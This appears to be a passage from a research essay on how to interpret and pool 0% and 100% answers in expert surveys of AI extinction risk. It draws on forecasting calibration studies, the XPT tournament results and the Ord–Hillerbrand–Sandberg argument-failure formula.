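By September 2024 the institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. An employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. A reader agreed, but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be very large. If the second form lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of a thousand and the experts' by a factor of ten thousand,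 both would end up near one in 300,000. Anyone citing the experts' 3% as a reason to worry about AI would then have to explain why the percentage form was the right one.

### Better ways to ask

In everyday decisions people tend to treat a very small probability as zero, but when asked to think about it, they overestimate it. Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute (2023) call this a "Heisenberg effect" in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, after the idea that measuring something disturbs it. So an analyst can't assume that more prompting produces more accurate answers.

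The simplest change is to ask for odds in the form "1 in X". Respondents then can't enter zero by accident, because no finite X produces it. But someone who sincerely believes the event is impossible can't answer either, unless the form has a separate box for "impossible".

A reader of Morris's post suggested asking for the order of magnitude first. The respondent chooses between "1 in 10 to 1 in 100", "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000" and so on, then narrows the answer down. People don't have to count zeros this way, or know how often lightning kills someone. But the list of categories has to end somewhere, and the follow-up experiment suggests that some people will pick the last one whatever it is. An open-ended final category ("less than 1 in a billion") would at least make clear that those answers are upper bounds rather than estimates.

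The institute has pursued comparison with known risks more than any other method. In the interview, Karger demonstrated it by asking Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. When Karger said the chance for lightning was one in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably killed more people and raised the estimate to one in 70,000, close to the roughly one in 50,000 that Karger gave as correct. Such comparisons therefore don't always lower estimates. This one worked because Rodriguez knew something about both dangers, but it is much less obvious whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than death by lightning.

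The reader also proposed showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise. A respondent who gives 1% to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics would learn that they have attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics. The check is stricter for zeros, because someone who gives 0% to extinction from all causes has also ruled out extinction from nuclear war, asteroids and everything else.

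The definition of extinction may need a similar check. Grilo pointed out in the comments on Morris that the XPT's definition, fewer than 5,000 survivors, requires the death of about 99.99994% of humanity. Many forecasters may have imagined something nearer 99%, which is far more likely. Asking about several levels of survival would show whether a respondent's 0% applies only to the most extreme level.

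The scale also affects how people forecast quantities. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) describes forecasters who drew probability distributions for figures about the epidemic. On an ordinary scale, their distributions tended to narrow around one value as the date approached, but on a logarithmic scale they stayed wide and gave probability to near-impossible outcomes. The extra width happened to help because the true values were larger than most people expected. The paper doesn't establish whether forecasters misunderstood the scale, and it proposes interviewing people who do and don't give probability to near-impossible events.

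A survey can do something similar with less effort by asking anyone who enters 0% whether they mean "impossible", "less than half a percent" or "I don't think this question has an answer". AI Impacts already asks test respondents to say aloud how they interpret its questions before it sends out the survey. Extending this to the real survey would take one extra line on the form and would show which row of the panel's table applies. The organizer should also ask people who enter 1%, 99% or 100% the same question, because if only people who enter 0% can revise their answers, the revisions can only raise the average.

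Researchers can test all these formats on events whose true frequency they know. Karger told Rodriguez that Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute, was leading a large experiment that did this, and that some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers about low probabilities than others. The experiment had covered only a few hundred people at that point, and Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up. A format that works for questions about lightning deaths may not work for AI extinction, which has no base rate. Karger suggested working towards such questions in stages, for example by asking about the risk of death by lightning in 50 years' time, where a base rate exists but is less reliable.

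### People who reject the question

Some experts who object to forecasts of AI catastrophe don't answer the surveys. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. For several of them, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will exist, which Dietterich noted isn't a given for every researcher. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part but later regretted it. He complained that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

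This kind of assumption causes a problem for respondents who think such machines are impossible. They are asked how likely the machines would be to cause extinction, given an event they think has probability zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability then gives 0/0. They can skip the question or enter a meaningless number. Skipping seems to be rare, since AI Impacts reports that respondents in 2023 answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Either few respondents objected to the assumption, or some objected but entered numbers anyway, and we can't tell which from the data.

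The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", reject probability estimates of AI risk altogether. They argue that it is a mistake to act on estimates that are so uncertain and have so little evidence behind them. Recording their position as a zero would misrepresent it, because anyone who thinks the evidence can't support 10% has the same reason to reject 0%.

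Defenders of the surveys reply that decisions require guesses, whether or not anyone writes them down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch without data from large statistical trials. Rough and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and doing nothing is also a choice. AI Impacts makes a similar point about policy, and adds that even unreliable guesses from researchers disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

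That is a good reply to the objection that nobody should ask, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular number deserves trust, and it doesn't provide a way to turn a refusal into a probability. Analysts who identify refusals should report the number and leave them out of the pool, perhaps adding the lowest and highest results they could have produced, found by counting them all as 0% and then all as 100%. Those limits are one percentage point apart if one answer in a hundred is a refusal, and 20 points apart if one in five is, as in the panel.

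### People who mean it

Some respondents mean exactly zero because they have an argument that AI can't cause extinction. They may argue, for example, that software has no goals of its own, or that no machine could reach every isolated community on Earth. If such an argument is sound, zero is the right answer. These respondents could reasonably object if an analyst replaced their considered opinion with a made-up number above zero.

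Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) offer an answer in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about scientific reports that put tiny probabilities on disasters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument against it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An argument for impossibility shows that P(X | A) is zero. The probability of the catastrophe also depends on the chance that the argument is wrong and on how dangerous the world would be in that case. Suppose the respondent is 95% confident in the argument and would put the risk at 2% if it failed. Then

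P(X) = 0 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 0.1%. The respondent can go on believing the argument and still has to report one in a thousand. In the panel, replacing the 0% with this figure gives a log-odds pool of 1.6%.

To judge how confident anyone could reasonably be in such an argument, Ord and colleagues look at error rates in science and medicine. One estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. If the risk is 2% when the argument fails, a respondent who reports less than one in a million must be at least 99.995% sure of the argument, and few arguments about the future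 of technology deserve that much confidence.

According to Ord and colleagues, an argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, because the model that applies the theory to the case is inadequate, or because the calculation contains a mistake. Arguments that AI can't be dangerous seldom involve much calculation, so most of the risk of error lies in the theory and the model. Suppose someone is 98% sure that systems trained only to predict text can't form goals, and 97% sure that, if this is true, nobody will build any other kind of powerful AI by 2100. Each step looks almost certain, but multiplying the two gives only about a 95% probability that both hold.

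One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the probability as easily as raise it. This is true of moderate estimates, but doubt can only raise an estimate of zero. Another objection is that no amount of work will remove the doubt completely. Ord and colleagues agree, but note that independent arguments reduce it. If the respondent has two independent arguments, each 95% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. With the same 2% risk in that case, the total is 0.005%, or one in 20,000. This calculation doesn't apply to two arguments that both assume progress in AI will soon stall, because they aren't independent.

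The respondent's best objection is that the 2% is arbitrary. With 99% confidence in the argument and a 0.1% risk if it fails, the answer is 0.001%, a hundredth of the earlier figure, and the panel's log-odds pool falls from 1.6% to 0.6%. The formula shows that a fallible person shouldn't report zero, which is close to Cromwell's rule, but choosing a number to replace it takes judgement. It would be better for the respondent to supply the confidence and the risk than for the analyst to invent them, and a survey could ask for both.

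The same reasoning applies to people who answer 100%, and it usually changes their answers more. Someone who is 95% confident in an argument that AI will certainly kill everyone, and who would otherwise put the risk at 40%, should report 97%. If the panel's answer of zero were 100% instead, this correction would lower the panel's log-odds pool from 100% to 11.5%.

### Zero by a certain date

Giving an event zero probability by a certain date is a much weaker claim than saying it will never happen. Someone can be sure that transformative AI won't arrive by the end of next year and still expect it within their lifetime. Survey questions sometimes fail to separate the two claims. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people for the probability that an event would have happened by a given year, but its instructions defined 0% as certainty that the thing is not the case or "will never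 occur". Respondents who were certain the event wouldn't happen by that year, but thought it might happen later, had no correct answer to give.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey had three versions of its question about extinction from AI, and each respondent who reached that part saw one of them. Only one version had a time limit, of 100 years. A zero on either of the other versions rules out extinction from AI at any time, but a zero on the time-limited version leaves open extinction after 100 years. An analyst who pools the three versions treats these zeros as equivalent.

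Forecasts can change greatly with the period and the outcomes a question covers. In a later project that Karger described to Rodriguez, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The sceptics put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the worried group put it at 25%. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a collapse in population and wellbeing, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group said 40%. Part of the sceptics' increase comes from the wider definition, but much of their disagreement with the other group seems to have been about timing. If a sceptic had rounded 0.1% down to zero, an analyst who took the zero to mean "AI is harmless" would have badly misread that person's view.

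Analysts can also create permanent zeros by accident when they convert a risk from one period to another. They usually assume a constant yearly risk, which turns a forecast of 0% by 2030 into 0% by 2100 and by any later date. The XPT's superforecasters clearly didn't assume a constant yearly risk. Their median of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly over the 78 years from 2023, would imply about 0.04% by 2030, but their median for 2030 was 0.0001%, some 400 times lower.

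AI Impacts' surveys about when AI will reach some milestone randomly assign each respondent one of two kinds of question. Some respondents give a probability for each of several dates, and others give a date for each of several probabilities. Only the first kind of question lets respondents answer zero or one for a particular date. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that rise from 0% towards 100%, to each person's answers and then average the curves.

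A gamma curve is above 0% at every future date and never quite reaches 100%, so it can't match an answer of exactly zero or one. Suppose a respondent gives 0% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 50% within 50. A gamma curve that fits these answers closely gives 1.7%, 9.4% and 50%, so the fitting replaces the zero with 1.7% without anyone choosing that value. Averaging the curves across respondents keeps the error small. If half of all respondents had given these answers, the pooled probability for the first 10 years would be less than one percentage point too high. But 1.7% is more than three times the largest number that rounds to zero on a whole-percent form, so an analyst interested in the near future should look at the original answers as well as the curves.

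The method works less well for people who answer 0% for every date. The fit keeps improving as the curve moves further into the future, so there is no best curve, and the result depends on where the software stops searching. Every curve in the family also eventually approaches 100%, so "never" is treated as "very late". If the survey asked separately whether the milestone will ever be reached, the analyst could set aside the probability of "never" and fit the curve only to the rest.

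## How dismissive and overconfident forecasters have fared

An analyst who knows exactly what a respondent meant by 0% still has to decide how far to trust the answer. Extreme answers should count for less if the people who give them tend to be careless or overconfident, but if those people tend to know something the others don't, discounting their answers gives too little weight to the best forecasts in the set. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, so the evidence comes from confident forecasts about politics and technology.

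### Experts who called events impossible

Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, each question listed three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them by likelihood. A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, reports that 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. About 15% of the events to which the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of those they considered sure things did not happen. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), the experts' specialty, years of experience and, for some, access to classified information made no difference to their accuracy.

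Rounding probably explains only part of the 15%. Experts who round to the nearest point give zero points only to outcomes they consider less than 5% likely. So if "little or no chance" meant zero points, these outcomes happened at least three times as often as the experts expected.

The dismissals still contained some information. One of the three outcomes happened each time, so the odds of an average outcome were 1 to 2, while the odds of a dismissed one were 15 to 85. By Bayes' rule, a dismissal therefore divided the odds by about 2.8. Evidence of that strength would lower a 5% risk of extinction only to 1.8%.

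The 15% can't replace zeros in forecasts of extinction, because it depends on how often the events in Tetlock's questions happened. In the five-person panel (0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%), replacing the 0% with 15% gives a log-odds pool of 4.4%, whereas dropping the 0% gives 3.2%. The most sceptical member's answer would therefore raise the group's estimate.

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when political experts are 90% confident of something, it happens about 70% of the time. The experts who did worst tended to be "hedgehogs", who explain everything through one big idea and are popular with the media because they sound sure of themselves. His examples include people who expect an environmental apocalypse and people who expect a boom, so the finding is equally a reason to distrust forecasts of 0% and 100%.

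### Certain forecasts in the Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts had little training in probability, no reward for accuracy and no prompt feedback. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had regular scores and feedback, and some had training. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of them made on 344 questions over three years. It left out the superforecasters. The tournament's sponsor had avoided events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely.

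Moore and colleagues defined a person's confidence in each forecast as the probability that person gave to the outcome they thought most likely. The researchers then checked how often that outcome happened.

| Forecasts | Confidence | How often the outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 65.4% on average | 63.3% |
| Those with 95% confidence | 95% | 90% |
| Those with complete certainty | 100% | 84% |

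Overall, the forecasters were overconfident by only 2.1 percentage points, which the paper's summary gives as 3%. But people who were certain were right less often than people who said 95%. About 38,600 forecasts, or 7.8% of the total, were made with certainty, and roughly 6,200 of those were wrong. If every forecast counts equally, the forecasts made with certainty account for 1.2 of the 2.1 points.

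The 16% error rate covers answers of 0% and 100% together, because someone who answers 0% on a yes/no question is 100% confident in "no". The paper doesn't report the two separately.

Forecasts that expressed certainty did worst when people made them soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues compare these forecasters to baseball players who swing for a home run and risk striking out. Certainty can be reasonable late in the question's run, because events may have nearly settled the answer. A forecast about extinction by 2100 is more like an early forecast.

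Brier scoring did little to discourage false certainty. Forecasters who are right 84% of the time when they say 100% worsen their expected score on those forecasts by only 0.16², or 0.026, compared with saying 84%.

Moore and colleagues also compared forecasters who worked alone with members of online teams of about 15, and forecasters who had an hour of training with those who had none. The organizers assigned people to these groups at random.

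| Overconfidence, percentage points | No training | One hour of training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Working in a team | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Training included a specific warning about overconfidence and had an effect that lasted all year, but accuracy still dropped for forecasts near 100% in all four groups. Forecasters with three years of experience were no better calibrated than beginners, and those who rated themselves as experts on a question did about as well as those who didn't. An analyst therefore can't assume a zero is reliable just because the forecaster is experienced or claims expertise.

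These results are a reason to treat forecasts of 0% and 100% as less than certain, but not to leave them out. Outcomes that forecasters called certain happened 84% of the time, while across all forecasts the outcome rated most likely happened 63.3% of the time. Some of that difference must come from easier questions and later forecasts, but an analyst who dropped every 0% and 100% would still have lost forecasts that were right more often than average.

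Moore and colleagues note that Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 points on average. They were overconfident by over 20 points when forecasting long-term outcomes in their own fields, and by about 3 points when forecasting short-term outcomes outside them. AI researchers who forecast AI in 2100 are making long-term forecasts in their own field, so the Good Judgment Project's small average error may be a poor guide to theirs.

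### What rounding loses

If forecasters are overconfident, rounding their answers to a few broad categories might improve them by making the extreme ones less extreme. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

Friedman and colleagues based their categories on the language of US intelligence reports. Phrases such as "we judge" only distinguish likely from unlikely, which gives two categories, while low, moderate and high confidence give three and the recommended words for probability give seven. Rounding the forecasts to these categories consistently reduced their accuracy. The loss didn't depend on extreme forecasts, short time horizons or the choice of scoring rule, and people of widely differing education and numeracy could make the finer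 distinctions.

For example, suppose an analyst sorts forecasts into seven equal ranges and replaces each forecast with the midpoint of its range. A forecast of 1% falls in the lowest range, from 0% to about 14%, and becomes 7%. If 1% was the correct probability, the change adds 0.04 to the expected logarithmic penalty.

Setting a floor for extreme answers is a form of rounding. A floor of 5% would merge forecasts of 1%, 3% and 5%, which people in this study could apparently tell apart to some extent. But the finest scale that Friedman and colleagues discuss is whole percentages, so their results are no evidence that people can distinguish 0.1% from one in a million. Raising every answer below 0.1% to 0.1% may lose nothing of value.

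### Forecasting no change for 25 years

A forecaster who gives every dramatic change a probability of zero will be right most of the time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, compared this strategy with real forecasts over periods of up to 25 years. In 1988, 13 people estimated which of 21 countries and other groups would declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions about nuclear weapons, as well as questions about changes to national borders.

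The form accepted only multiples of 10%, and people were instructed to round probabilities below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero. These zeros don't necessarily mean that people thought the outcome was impossible.

The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Event | Years ahead | Share that happened | Zero for everything | All forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
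| Declaring nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Declaring nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Declaring nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Border change or secession | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Border change or secession | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Border change or secession | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Answering zero every time beat the forecasters only in the first row. Its Brier score equals the share of events that happened, because each event that happened scores one and the rest score zero, so it gets worse as the period grows. The forecasters also did worse over longer periods, but still better than answering zero. Under the logarithmic score, answering zero would have earned an infinite penalty in every row. The forecasters would also have earned one whenever an event they had put at zero happened, so Tetlock and colleagues changed zeros to 1% before calculating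 those scores.

In the Wharton interview, Tetlock said that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. If that holds for AI, an analyst should be more suspicious of a zero for 2100 than of a zero for next year. But the researchers deliberately chose kinds of events that were neither very common nor very rare over 25 years, so always answering zero was bound to fail eventually, and nobody has made such a selection for human extinction.

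The study also found that experts' dismissals were more reliable in some fields than in others. On nuclear weapons, 2% of the events that experts put below 50% happened, compared with 4% for non-experts. On borders, the figures were 9% and 10%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has no equally reliable principles for predicting when borders will move. Building AI is engineering too, but whether AI leads to extinction also depends on how people and governments behave, and on machines that don't exist yet.

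### Who underestimated AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks the XPT participants' forecasts against what happened. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI's performance in mathematics and on language tests. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned in 2022 to the actual outcomes.

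| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters missed by more. An analyst who gave the two groups equal weight in 2022 and then updated by Bayes' rule on any one of the four results would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Updating on all four would raise the odds to 65 to 1 if the results were independent. But all four depended on how quickly language models were improving, so they are close to being a single piece of evidence.

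The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

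Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants in the XPT did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or low-probability events that didn't happen. This result is the best evidence in the XPT for dismissing dramatic forecasts. However, extending the current trend can imply enormous change when a technology is improving quickly.

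Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months of AI progress that followed them. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that a reader would have done well by assuming that what those leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

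Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and so might be expected to favour this conclusion. But the same article estimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and progress also outpaced those estimates.

The XPT's forecasts date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to collect experts' predictions about AI progress repeatedly. Surveying the same people repeatedly could show whether those who start close to zero change their minds when AI does something they had thought nearly impossible.

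### Why sceptics about extinction may still be right

Someone can be badly wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Leaving aside the danger from weaker systems, the risk is the product of two probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(powerful AI) × P(extinction | powerful AI)

Suppose a sceptic in 2022 gave a 10% chance that powerful AI would be built and a 1% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, for a combined probability of 0.1%. Recent progress might persuade the sceptic to raise the first figure to 90%. The combined probability would then be 0.9%, nine times as high but still far below the 27% of someone who gives 90% and 30%. Almost all the remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, which neither mathematics tests nor company revenues can settle.

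An analyst needs to know why a respondent answered zero. If the reason was that machines would never do advanced mathematics, it has proved wrong. If the reason was that capable machines would remain under human control, the forecasting errors of the past few years have little direct bearing on it. They might matter indirectly, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe.

Forecasts at the other extreme are also untested. Karger and colleagues suspect that the XPT participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts because nobody could soon prove them wrong.

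A more charitable explanation is that the calm short-range forecasts and the high long-range ones are consistent. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after 2040 should make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. On either explanation, short-range accuracy can't show whether the high long-range forecasts are right. In the XPT, short-range accuracy was not clearly related to views about existential risk.

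### How little a clean record can prove

Suppose an event has the same probability p of happening in each of N independent cases. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^N. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

This is the 95% upper bound on p. If p were any higher, the chance of seeing no occurrences would have been below 5%.

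| Independent cases with no occurrence | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 38 | 7.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3 million | one in a million |

Even if all 38 resolved XPT questions had been about equally unlikely events, and none had happened, the record would have been consistent with each event having a 7% probability. A track record alone could justify the superforecasters' median forecast of one in a million for extinction from AI by 2030 only if it covered about three million comparable cases.

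A forecaster's record is also weak evidence about which of two low forecasts is better. Suppose one person gives each of 100 events a probability of one in a thousand, and another gives each one in a million. If none of the events happens, the evidence favours the second person by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 3,000 events, none of which happened, to reach 20 to 1.

A forecaster's record can expose false certainty much more easily than it can confirm true near-certainty. If 16% of someone's certain forecasts are wrong, as in the Good Judgment Project, 18 independent ones have about a 96% chance of including at least one error. An analyst could therefore test survey respondents by asking them a few dozen short-range questions and checking the answers they marked 0% or 100%. An error among those answers would be a reason to give the respondent's zero for extinction less weight, though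 a perfect score would not show that the zero was right.

These calculations assume that cases are independent, which is seldom true of cases involving AI. Fifty releases of similar AI models might all have been safe for the same reason, such as the models being too weak to do much harm. If so, they would be little evidence that a stronger model is safe.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers had seemed between 10% and 90% likely, as Tetlock, Lu and Mellers point out in *False Dichotomy Alert*. Nobody had tested whether the same people, or the same training, would do well on very rare events, and finding out could take centuries. A review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, also found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods do so over long ones.

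In the 1997 study, experts on nuclear proliferation put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the other participants put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse, with an average logarithmic penalty of 3.21 against 2.63 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we will never know whether the true yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war is 28%.
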